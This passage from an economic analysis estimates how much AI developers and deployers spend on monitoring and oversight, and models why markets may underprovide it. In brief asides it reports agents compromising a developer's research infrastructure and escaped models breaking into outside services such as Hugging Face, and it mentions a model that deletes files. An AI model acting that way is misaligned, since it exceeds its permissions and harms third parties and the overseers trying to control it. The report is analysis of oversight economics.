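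The monitoring overhead grows automatically with AI use. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. If the 20% overhead applied to this use, monitoring would add more than $120 a day for the median researcher and more than $1,400 for each of the heaviest users.

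### Delay as a cost

Pauses in training can cost a developer more than monitoring does, but no budget lists them as oversight. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for model training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller experiments continued. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a figure.

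After the August 7 finding about Astra, OpenAI allowed the model to run only in more secure research environments. Some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads were still paused on August 18. According to OpenAI, computing assigned to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the week after the finding, while computing for other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed.

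If Astra's allocation started at 100, it lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3. That gain was a 17.2% rise, so the other models must have started at about 293. Astra-class work therefore fell from about a quarter of the total to a little over a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI takes this as evidence that computing power stays valuable under new controls and will shift to other uses. The Next Web is more critical, and concludes that the restriction mostly moved the chips elsewhere, even at a company that wanted it to work. Both readings fit the data. The shift reduced what OpenAI gave up by being cautious, but it also means that restricting one model slowed the company's overall research much less than one would expect from the 59.2% figure. One week is also a short period, and Astra's allocation was already unusual because most Astra-class runs between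 July 20 and August 6 tested improvements to safety and security.

The cost of such a restriction is the value of the lost work minus the value of whatever replaces it. Suppose a developer has $100 million of computing a month assigned to a restricted model and sees the same shift. Chips worth $8.9 million a month sit idle. Another $50.3 million goes to other models, and if that work is worth 80% as much to the company as the work it replaces, the company loses a further $10.1 million. The total loss is $19 million a month, but the company's accounts would show at most the $8.9 million in idle chips.

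Delaying a product costs more. If a model would add $500 million a month in revenue, a two-week delay costs the developer about $230 million, less whatever it saves by not serving those customers. OpenAI seems to have limited this loss. The Next Web reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra went on sale on September 3.

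Forgone revenue affects how much oversight companies choose, although it is not oversight spending. A manager deciding whether to investigate an alarm will consider the delay as well as the cost of the investigators. Spending on good monitors can also shorten delays if it lets a company resume some work while other work waits.

### Publishing computing use by purpose

Developers don't publish their coverage or inference fraction, so outsiders have to guess at both. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its computing among different purposes. This would supply much of the missing information, though the proposal's main aim is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its work on more powerful AI by moving chips to other uses.

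The company would first log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours to a common unit, since a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. It would then sort the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human judgment, and an outside auditor would check the result. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest including the reports first in the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later in financial disclosures or other channels where false statements carry liability.

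They illustrate the result with an invented company that is not slowing down:

| Purpose | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

From such a table, an outsider could see that misuse classifiers took 4% of computing, or 19% of the computing that served customers. Safety research would be harder to separate. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Training that makes a model both more useful and less dangerous would go entirely into the 64%, whereas the extra-cost rule would count part of it as oversight. The 4% for other research could also include projects unrelated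 to safety. The published categories would therefore give only a rough idea of total oversight.

Accuracy is another difficulty. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to misreport. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points would be tolerable for a category as large as capabilities research, but it would exceed the entire 4% for classifiers.

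The underlying logs would be more useful for measuring oversight than the public table. Under the proposal, the log entry for each monitoring job would identify the jobs being monitored. An auditor could add up the computing used by those jobs to find the coverage, then divide the monitors' computing by that total to find the overhead. Both could be calculated separately for customers' requests, internal agents and training runs. Neither number could be worked out from the public table, but a company that already kept these logs could publish both with little extra work.

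## A combined estimate of the oversight share

Rough central estimates of the oversight share are 7% for a leading developer, 19% for a deployer (the average US firm that uses AI), and 16% for the US economy. All three are original calculations that combine published figures with assumptions, and the last column of the table shows which inputs are published and which are assumed. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year for the developer and the economy, and in dollars per employee per year for the deployer.

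| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: inference as a share of computing | 50% | 65% | 80% | Assumed from published cost splits |
| Developer: coverage | 10% | 30% | 80% | Assumed |
| Developer: monitoring overhead | 10% | 20% | 25% | Central value published, range assumed |
| Developer: cost of monitors | 0.20 | 1.50 | 5.52 | Calculated |
| Developer: safety team's share of research computing | 1% | 4% | 10% | Assumed |
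| Developer: safety team's computing and pay | 0.56 | 1.40 | 3.08 | Calculated |
| Developer: testing and review by other staff | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.70 | Assumed 2%, 5% and 10% of payroll |
| Developer's oversight share | 1.9% | 6.9% | 19.8% | Calculated, out of $47 billion |
| Deployer: oversight tools and staff | $14 | $62 | $225 | 0.7%, 3% and 10.9% of a $2,068 AI bill |
| Deployer: minutes of checking per employee per day | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Assumed |
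| Deployer: cost of checking | $104 | $417 | $2,083 | Calculated at $50 an hour, 250 days |
| Deployer's oversight share | 5.5% | 19.3% | 55.6% | Calculated |
| Economy: developers' oversight | 4.0 | 14.5 | 41.6 | Calculated, share of $210 billion |
| Economy: deployers' tools and staff | 2.0 | 8.4 | 30.5 | Calculated, share of $280 billion |
| Economy: deployers' checking time | 14.1 | 56.4 | 282.1 | Calculated for 135 million employees |
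| Economy: all AI spending | 454 | 496 | 722 | Calculated, without double counting |
| Economy's oversight share | 4.4% | 16.0% | 49.1% | Calculated |

### A leading developer

The developer in the table is the hypothetical company used earlier to estimate safety spending, which spends $40 billion a year on computing and $7 billion on payroll. Research takes 70% of its computing and serving customers takes 30%. This split is based on *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which reports that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If half the research computing runs models instead of training them, inference makes up 65% of the total.

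OpenAI's fraction may be higher. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for its products from August to December 2025. Five months of its reported $16 billion cloud bill for that year is $6.7 billion, so serving customers used up to 60% of its computing. Adding half of the remainder gives 80%, the high value in the table.

With 30% coverage and OpenAI's overhead of 20%, monitors add 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 3.9%, to the computing bill. That makes them 3.8% of the new total, or $1.5 billion. The low case assumes that a developer monitors only its riskiest work, and the high case assumes that it monitors nearly everything except short conversations. A company such as xAI, which has two or three full-time safety staff by Olson's count, could fall below the low case.

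The $47 billion leaves out marketing, offices and other operating costs. If these were added in the same proportions that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, excluding its unusual charge for matching donations, the central share would fall from 6.9% to about 5%.

### The average deployer

The low value for tools and staff starts from Gartner's figures, in which products that secure or govern AI make up 0.24% of AI spending outside infrastructure. If software is 35% of dedicated oversight spending, as it is of security budgets, tools and staff together come to 0.7%. The high value is the security ratio of 10.9%. The central value of 3% is close to the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is a better midpoint than the ordinary average because the high value is about fifteen times the low one.

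Let *B* be the AI bill per employee, *g* the fraction of it that pays for tools and oversight staff, and *H* the yearly cost of checking time. The deployer's oversight share is

(gB + H) / (B + H)

The checking time is an average over all employees, including those who never use AI. An average of two minutes a day could mean that a fifth of employees spend ten minutes each checking AI output. The estimate assumes $50 an hour for a mixed workforce, which is lower than the rates used earlier for programmers and claims handlers. At $80 an hour, the central estimate of the oversight share would be 27%.

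This deployer is more representative of the average dollar spent on AI than of the median firm, which spends no more than $200 per employee on AI. At $200, thirty seconds of checking per employee per day would bring the oversight share to 36%. If a firm records only tools and staff, its share is *g*, or about 3%.

### Counting each cost once

A deployer's model fee can pay for the developer's monitoring. Suppose a deployer pays a developer $100 to use a model and spends another $20 checking the output. The developer spends the whole $100, including $7 on oversight. Oversight is then $27 of the $120 that went into the system, or 22.5%. Adding the two companies' budgets would count the $100 fee twice, giving a total of $220 and an oversight share of only 12%.

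The opposite mistake is to count the $7 at both companies. The deployer could reasonably say that its fee bought some oversight, but adding that to what the developer reports would give $34 out of $120, or 28%. For an economy-wide total, the safest rule is to record each activity at the organization that carries it out, then subtract the fees between organizations.

A deployer can still estimate how much oversight its own money pays for, but adding the result to the developer's total would count the same spending twice. If half of the $2,068 bill goes to a developer that spends 6.9% on oversight, it pays for another $71 of oversight. This raises the central estimate of the deployer's oversight share from 19% to 22%.

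Customers' fees would be a poor measure of what developers spend on oversight because investors pay for much of it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025. Customers therefore covered only 38% of its costs.

Double counting can also happen inside a developer. If the safety team runs the monitors, its computing budget may already include them, so adding both lines from the table could count them twice. In the central case, the safety team uses $1.12 billion of computing. If all of that went to monitors, removing the duplicate would cut the developer's share from 6.9% to 4.5%.

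### Weighting developers and deployers

The economy-wide estimate covers private US firms and the five developers with the most computing power, all of them American. Only some of those five disclose what they spend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) helps fill the gap by estimating how much of the world's AI computing each one used at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers that the company had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on how long buyers take to install chips, so OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%, and with xAI the share was 20% to 30%. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, but Epoch AI is less sure of this because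 both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Together, the five probably used less than half.

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to testimony by its president that Epoch AI cites. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months at $18.8 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the two companies will spend about $79 billion together. If they account for 17.5% of world computing and all five companies account for 40%, the five would spend about $180 billion. Adding payroll in the same proportion as at the hypothetical developer brings the total to $210 billion.

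For US firms, the calculation adds the $280 billion that Barrero and colleagues estimated, plus the firms' checking time. It then subtracts the fees that US firms pay developers. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion in January. Some of that revenue comes from consumers and other countries, so the calculation assumes $50 billion of overlap for the year. Without the subtraction, the central share would be 14.5% instead of 16%.

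The result is a weighted average. If *w* is the developers' part of all this spending, the economy's share is

w × (developers' share) + (1 − w) × (deployers' share)

In the central case, the weight *w* is 42%. The deployers' share is 22.6%, higher than the table's 19.3%, because their spending no longer includes the fees. Using Epoch AI's 40% of computing as the weight, with the table's two shares, gives a similar result of 14%. But computing is a rough substitute for spending, because the time employees spend checking uses almost no computing.

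The developers' weight in the combined estimate is likely to rise. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep expanding their computing a third faster than the world does, their part of the world total will double in two and a half years. That would lower the economy's oversight share toward the developers' 7%, even if no organization cut its oversight.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, shows which ones matter. These are also original calculations.

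| Input and its range | Oversight share affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 10% to 80% | Developer | 4.8% to 11.7% |
| Safety team's share of research computing, 1% to 10% | Developer | 5.1% to 10.5% |
| Monitoring overhead, 10% to 25% | Developer | 5.4% to 7.7% |
| Checking time, 0.5 to 10 minutes a day | Deployer | 7.7% to 51.7% |
| Tools and staff, 0.7% to 10.9% of the bill | Deployer | 17.4% to 25.8% |
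| Checking time, 0.5 to 10 minutes a day | Economy | 8.1% to 42.2% |
| Developers' coverage, 10% to 80% | Economy | 15.1% to 18.0% |
| Developers' spending, $278 billion to $162 billion | Economy | 14.9% to 16.9% |

The estimate for developers depends most on coverage, followed closely by the safety team's computing. The estimates for deployers and the economy depend most on how much time people spend checking AI. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's shares, which produces the range for developers' spending, changes the economy's result by only two percentage points. A good survey of how long employees spend checking AI would improve the estimate far more than better data on chips.

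The low and high columns of the main table are too pessimistic about the uncertainty, because they assume that every input is at its worst value at once. Multiplying the low values for inference, coverage and overhead gives 0.005, and multiplying the high values gives 0.16, which is 32 times as much. If the three inputs vary independently, the extremes will seldom coincide. Let *W* be the high value of an input divided by its low value. The combined width is then

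ln W = √[(ln W₁)² + (ln W₂)² + (ln W₃)²]

The three widths are 1.6, 8 and 2.5. The formula gives a combined width of about 10, compared with 32 if the widths are multiplied together. Almost all of the combined width comes from coverage.

The same idea can be applied to the shares by adding the squares of the separate changes and taking the square root. This gives ranges of about 4% to 13% for the developer, 7% to 52% for the deployer and 8% to 43% for the economy. The last two ranges narrow less because a single input causes most of the uncertainty in each, so the other inputs can offset little of it. The inputs are also not fully independent. A developer that extends its monitoring to all its work has a strong reason to make the monitors cheaper, which would narrow the developer's range further.

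### Earlier totals for AI safety

Published totals for "AI safety" are much smaller than these estimates, mainly because they count different spending. Most come from people who study charitable funding. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023, updated January 2025) collected several of these totals and added an estimate for companies. It defined AI safety as research on risks from advanced AI, leaving out work on privacy, fairness and disinformation. It also removed grants from one fund to another, which would otherwise be counted twice, a problem that model fees also raise.

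| Who made the estimate | Year covered | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2017 | AI safety spending | $9 million |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | 2019 | Spending by the effective altruism movement | $40 million |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | 2020 | Efforts to reduce AI risk | $10–50 million |
| McAleese | About 2023 | Safety teams at four companies | $32 million |

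For the companies, McAleese multiplied the estimated size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. This gave a combined total of $19 million to $54 million for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. McAleese called the estimate conservative because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than the nonprofits used to set the multiplier. The central estimate for one large developer's safety team is now $1.4 billion, about 44 times McAleese's total for all four companies. Computing accounts for $1.12 billion of the new estimate.

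Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) reported that 11 major US safety organizations would spend $133 million in 2025, less than leading developers together spend in a day. OpenAI's reported 2025 costs come to $93 million a day, so the comparison is plausible once other developers are included. But the comparison is between outside organizations' spending and companies' total spending, and it doesn't count the companies' own safety work as oversight.

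The most recent total comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants. Its entries for 11 funders add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The bulletin warns that some money appears under two funders, and many of its figures are guesses. For example, it doubled an increase recorded by June to estimate a full year of giving through Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors.

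Even at $1.8 billion, outside funding would be an eighth of the central estimate for the five developers' own oversight. Adding all of it to the economy's total would raise the oversight share from 16.0% to 16.3%. Some of it also pays for campaigning or training, which don't involve checking any AI system.

### Why "under 1%" and "20%" can both be right

The share spent on monitors depends on the total it is measured against. In the central case, monitors use 20% as much computing as the inference they check. This monitoring accounts for 3.8% of all the developer's computing and 3.2% of its spending on computing and staff. If all five leading developers spent at that rate, their monitors would cost $6.7 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the $2.59 trillion that Gartner forecast in May for worldwide AI spending in 2026.

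Mistakes arise when someone applies a percentage of one total to another. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly reports the overhead as relative to the monitored work, but then describes it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", when it could be at most a sixth.

An "under 1%" figure can be just as misleading. The $2.8 billion that buyers will spend on products to secure or govern AI is 0.1% of Gartner's total, but it leaves out developers' monitors and employees' time. The 19% estimate for deployers is close to OpenAI's 20% only by coincidence, because most of the 19% is the cost of people reading AI output.

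## Whether markets supply too little monitoring

An oversight share of 7% or 19% could be too low, too high or about right, depending on what more oversight would achieve. The usual economic argument is that firms left to themselves will spend too little:

1. A firm spends on oversight until the next dollar would save it only a dollar.
2. Part of the harm its AI can cause falls on other people.
3. Lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation return only some of that harm to the firm.
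4. The firm therefore stops spending while another dollar would still save society more than a dollar.

Harm to other people is an externality, meaning a cost that doesn't show up in the decision-maker's own accounts. Monitoring is underprovided when another dollar spent on it would save society more than a dollar of expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The conclusion that markets supply too little monitoring follows from the premises, but the shortfall could be trivial or enormous.

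### What a firm spends to protect itself

The standard model of this decision comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. If the firm spends *z*, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The firm picks *z* to maximize

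[v − S(z, v)]L − z

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spends. For AI monitoring, *v* can stand for the probability that a failure gets past the firm unnoticed. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar reduces the risk, that each one reduces it by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. One simple function with these properties is

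S = v/(αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm's best choice is then

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

or zero if this is negative. Suppose *v* is 0.5, *L* is $10 million and α is one per million dollars, so that the first million halves the risk. Without protection, the firm expects to lose $5 million. It does best by spending $1.24 million, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from 50% to 22% and the expected loss to $2.24 million.

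Even a firm that spends the amount that is best for itself therefore has failures fairly often. Gordon and Loeb overlook this when they cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected security breaches within a year and infer that many firms seem to invest too little in security. Frequent AI incidents are equally weak evidence that markets supply too little monitoring, unless we also know what preventing them would have cost.

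If the same failure would also do $30 million of harm to other people, *L* for society is $40 million and the best level of spending is $3.47 million. The firm still spends $1.24 million, although another dollar would save the firm one dollar and society four. Total harm is four times the firm's own loss, but it justifies only 2.8 times the spending because each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

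The table shows what happens if the firm has to pay for some of the harm to others. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Share of outside harm the firm pays for | Firm's spending | Expected harm that remains, to everyone | Spending plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.24 | 8.94 | 10.18 |
| 25% | 1.96 | 6.76 | 8.72 |
| 50% | 2.54 | 5.66 | 8.19 |
| 75% | 3.03 | 4.96 | 7.99 |
| 100% | 3.47 | 4.47 | 7.94 |

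Underprovision costs society $2.24 million in this example, and making the firm pay for half the outside harm eliminates 89% of that cost. The firm's spending can therefore be nearly right even if the courts and the market don't make it bear all the harm. The serious cases are those in which it bears almost none. If the firm's own *L* were $2 million instead of $10 million, it would spend nothing, while the best amount for society would be $3 million.

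### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm should spend no more than vL/e, or about 37% of its expected loss, where *e* is about 2.718. They proved this for two classes of S, one of which is the function above with its denominator raised to any power of one or more. When the power is one, as in the example, the maximum is 25% of the expected loss, and the firm spends 24.7%.

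In the other class, S = v^(αz+1), very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that a firm may do best to leave them unprotected. If *L* is $400,000 and α is 0.00001 per dollar, protection pays only when *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7, so a firm with a vulnerability of 0.8 would spend nothing. But if harm to others raised the total *L* to $1.6 million, the best amount for society would be about $470,000. The AI equivalent is a kind of misbehavior that cheap monitors almost always miss. A firm could reasonably decide not to look for it, even if the search would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

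The 37% limit applies to the expected loss of whoever decides how much to spend. In the earlier example, the socially best spending of $3.47 million is 17% of the $20 million that society expects to lose, but 69% of the firm's own expected loss. A company that spends more than 37% of its own expected loss on monitoring may therefore be spending too little.

The limit also depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for every function that meets their conditions, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it doesn't. His counterexample is

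S = v(1 − z/b)^k

where *b* is the amount of money that would remove the risk entirely. The firm's best spending can approach 50% of its expected loss as *k* falls toward 2. This function reaches zero risk, which Gordon and Loeb had ruled out, but Willemson points out that one can change its far end to keep some risk without affecting the firm's choice. If one also drops a technical condition about the smoothness of the curve, *k* can fall toward 1 and the best spending can approach 100%. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk as the last, so a firm that finds the first dollar worthwhile should continue almost until the risk is gone.

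Willemson adds that there is no reason to think any of these functions describes real protection. That is also the main obstacle to applying the model to AI. Guan and colleagues found that monitors catch more when they use more computing. This gives a few points on such a curve, but converting them into dollars of harm prevented requires knowing how often serious failures occur and what they cost.

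### Whether firms weigh costs this way

A firm can follow the model only if it knows *v*, *L* and *S*. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities, and they leave out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security. Firms seem to set budgets by cruder rules, such as the routine annual adjustments that were common in the RH-ISAC survey.

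This makes the size of any underprovision harder to predict, but it doesn't make underprovision unlikely. A firm that budgets by habit could spend more on monitoring than its own interest requires. But to reach the social optimum in the example, it would have to spend 2.8 times that amount, and nothing about budgeting by habit makes that likely.

A more substantial objection is that some developers want more than profit. Their founders and many of their employees say they care about preventing disasters, and they might fund oversight even if it loses money. OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a developer will sometimes accept a large cost, although OpenAI was also protecting its own infrastructure.

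Competition limits how much even a well-intentioned company will spend on oversight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if monitoring showed a need for more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company on its own, but would carry out its other proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry did the same. Such a company spends more on oversight than a pure profit-maximizer would, but it still counts business lost to less careful competitors as a cost of oversight. Society should mostly ignore that loss, because the competitors gain what the company loses.

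### How much harm falls on others

The premise that outsiders bear part of the harm is the easiest to defend. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also warned that externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in ordinary computer security. In AI, for example, Hugging Face and the other services that OpenAI's escaped models broke into in July 2026 had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests.

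Expert opinion supports this view. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The specialists judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the 24 risks in the study, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing them. The researchers conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

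The study's experts thought that if organizations continued with business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are averages of personal beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the rating scale could move some risks across the 10% line. The argument about externalities also holds at lower probabilities. A 1% chance of a $100 billion loss is still an expected loss of $1 billion, and no single developer would bear all of it.

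However, developers have less commercial reason to prevent harm to the general public than harm to their users. A user who suffers from a bad product can complain, switch to a competitor or refuse to renew a contract. Someone whose bank account is emptied with the help of an AI system they have never used cannot put this pressure on the developer, because they are not a customer.

### What comes back to the firm

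Lawsuits make a firm pay for the harm it causes only if the victims discover the harm, trace it to the firm and can afford to sue. Tracing can be difficult even when the harm is obvious. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, where experts needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from. An AI failure may involve a developer, a deployer, a company that supplied a tool and a user who wrote a careless instruction, and each can blame the others.

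Customers are a weaker check than they seem because they can't easily judge what they are buying. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore made this argument about software security in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), comparing secure software to good used cars in a market full of bad ones. Suppose a well-monitored AI service costs $120 to provide and a poorly monitored one costs $100. Buyers would pay $150 for the first and $110 for the second but can't tell them apart. If half the services are well monitored, buyers will pay the average of $130, so careless providers will make $30 and careful ones $10. Some careful providers will then cut their monitoring. Once only a fifth of services are well monitored, buyers will pay just $118, and careful providers will lose money on every sale. The well-monitored services will disappear, even though buyers valued them at $30 more than they cost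 to provide.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical paper published by the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar result for firms that hold their clients' data. In its model, clients can't observe how much a firm spends on security. Firms may signal their spending to attract clients, but they still underinvest. AI monitoring is also hard for customers to observe. A customer can measure a model's speed and price within an hour, but would need to stage hundreds of failures to learn how many the developer's monitors catch. Large customers can demand test results or contractual guarantees, while small ones mostly have to trust the provider.

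But a failure can also cost a company more than it costs society. When a company's chatbot makes an embarrassing mistake, some customers move to competitors. The company loses those sales, but they aren't a loss to society because competitors gain them. Suppose a failure harms customers by $1 million and costs the company $10 million in profit, of which competitors pick up $9 million. Society's total loss is $2 million. With the same *v* and α as before, the company would spend $1.24 million on prevention, while the socially best amount would be zero.

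Reputation is an unreliable substitute for liability because the reputational damage from a failure grows with the attention it gets. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may therefore hurt its owner more than an automated system that turns down thousands of qualified borrowers with little publicity.

### Harm too large to pay for or insure

A company can't pay for more harm than its assets cover, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm costs the shareholders nothing.

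Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $500 million, because even perfect courts could not make them lose more than the company is worth. If the first $100 million of yearly monitoring would halve the risk, and further spending followed the same formula as before, the owners would want to spend $124 million, while the best amount for society would be $607 million. The owners would also have no financial reason to pay for measures that would reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, since they would lose the company either way.

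Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from their model because people will usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. With catastrophes included, society's best level of spending would be even higher than $607 million.

Insurance could solve part of this problem. An insurer that covers harm to outsiders has a reason to inspect a company's monitoring and charge less if the monitoring is good. The company then pays for the risk every year through its premium, instead of ignoring the risk until a disaster bankrupts it. This works only if insurers can tell a careful company from a careless one. Kunreuther and Heal warn that if insurers can't, insurance discourages protection, because the company knows someone else will pay.

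Insurance may not be available for the worst AI harms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warns in the filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the resulting harm. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a document, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that Anthropic doesn't expect insurance to cover one.

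The lack of expertise may be temporary. Insurers who covered cyberattacks also began with little reliable data on losses, and often needed intrusive access to a firm's systems to judge its risk. EconoFact, an economics publication, notes that coverage became more available as incidents accumulated. Insurers could learn about ordinary AI failures in the same way, but they can't learn about extinction from experience or collect enough in premiums to cover it.

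Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly a criticism of prospectuses in general, which exist to inform investors. It also illustrates the externality, because a harm to the public belongs in a prospectus only to the extent that it could reduce the value of the shares.

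### When one firm's safety depends on another's

Firms' AI systems interact, so one firm's monitoring can also affect the harm that other firms' AI causes. If an attacker takes control of a supplier's purchasing agent, that agent may send harmful instructions to every customer's agents. Even a customer that monitors its own agents carefully can be harmed if the supplier monitors poorly.

Kunreuther and Heal model this problem with two airlines that must decide whether to screen luggage. Screening removes the risk from an airline's own passengers but not from bags that arrive on the other airline. Let *p* be the probability of a loss that starts at an unprotected firm, *q* the probability that an unprotected firm passes a loss on to the other, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of protection. With *p* at 0.2, *q* at 0.3, *L* at 100 and *c* at 17, each firm faces these expected costs:

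| | Other firm protects | Other firm doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 17 | 17 + 30 = 47 |
| Firm doesn't protect | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 |

The 0.8 in the last cell comes from assuming that a firm can suffer the loss only once, so contagion matters only if the firm hasn't already suffered a loss of its own.

If the other firm protects, protection is worthwhile because it costs 17 and saves 20. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only 14, since there is a 30% chance that the loss will arrive anyway. Both firms protecting is therefore stable, and so is neither protecting. Each firm would save 27 if they moved from the bad outcome to the good one, but a firm that moved alone would lose 3. This situation arises whenever

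pL(1 − q) < c < pL

At a higher cost, such as 25, neither firm would protect itself even if it knew the other would, although both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises aren't enough because each firm gains by breaking them. At a cost of 17, a believable promise would be enough.

Differences between firms can also lead both to protect themselves when otherwise neither would. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, study when a change by some firms leads others to protect themselves. If protection cost one of the two firms only 13, that firm would protect itself regardless of what the other did. The second firm, still facing a cost of 17, would then find protection worthwhile too. Similarly, one large developer or deployer with unusually low monitoring costs could lead others to monitor.

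The number of firms also matters, and how much it matters depends on how harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a computer virus can infect a whole network. If *q* is 0.1 and none of the other firms protects itself, an airline in a group of ten would pay up to 18.1 for protection, while the owner of a computer in a network of ten would pay up to 7.7. With fifty members, the airline would still pay about 18.1, but the computer owner would pay 0.11, because another computer would almost certainly infect theirs anyway. A harmful instruction that AI agents copy and pass along is like the virus, while a mistaken order that one agent sends to one supplier is more like the bomb.

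In the model, a firm can't check what arrives from others, though Kunreuther and Heal note that the Israeli airline El Al was an exception and screened transferred bags. A firm that monitors incoming messages as well as its own agents gets more for its money and depends less on its neighbors, so the bad outcome isn't inevitable. But several firms may then inspect the same message because none trusts the sender, and these repeated inspections cost more than one good check at the source.

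### Free riding on other firms' checks

Firms can also benefit from one another's oversight without paying for it. If one deployer discovers that a popular model deletes files when it misreads an instruction, the developer can fix the fault for everyone, so each deployer would rather someone else did the testing.

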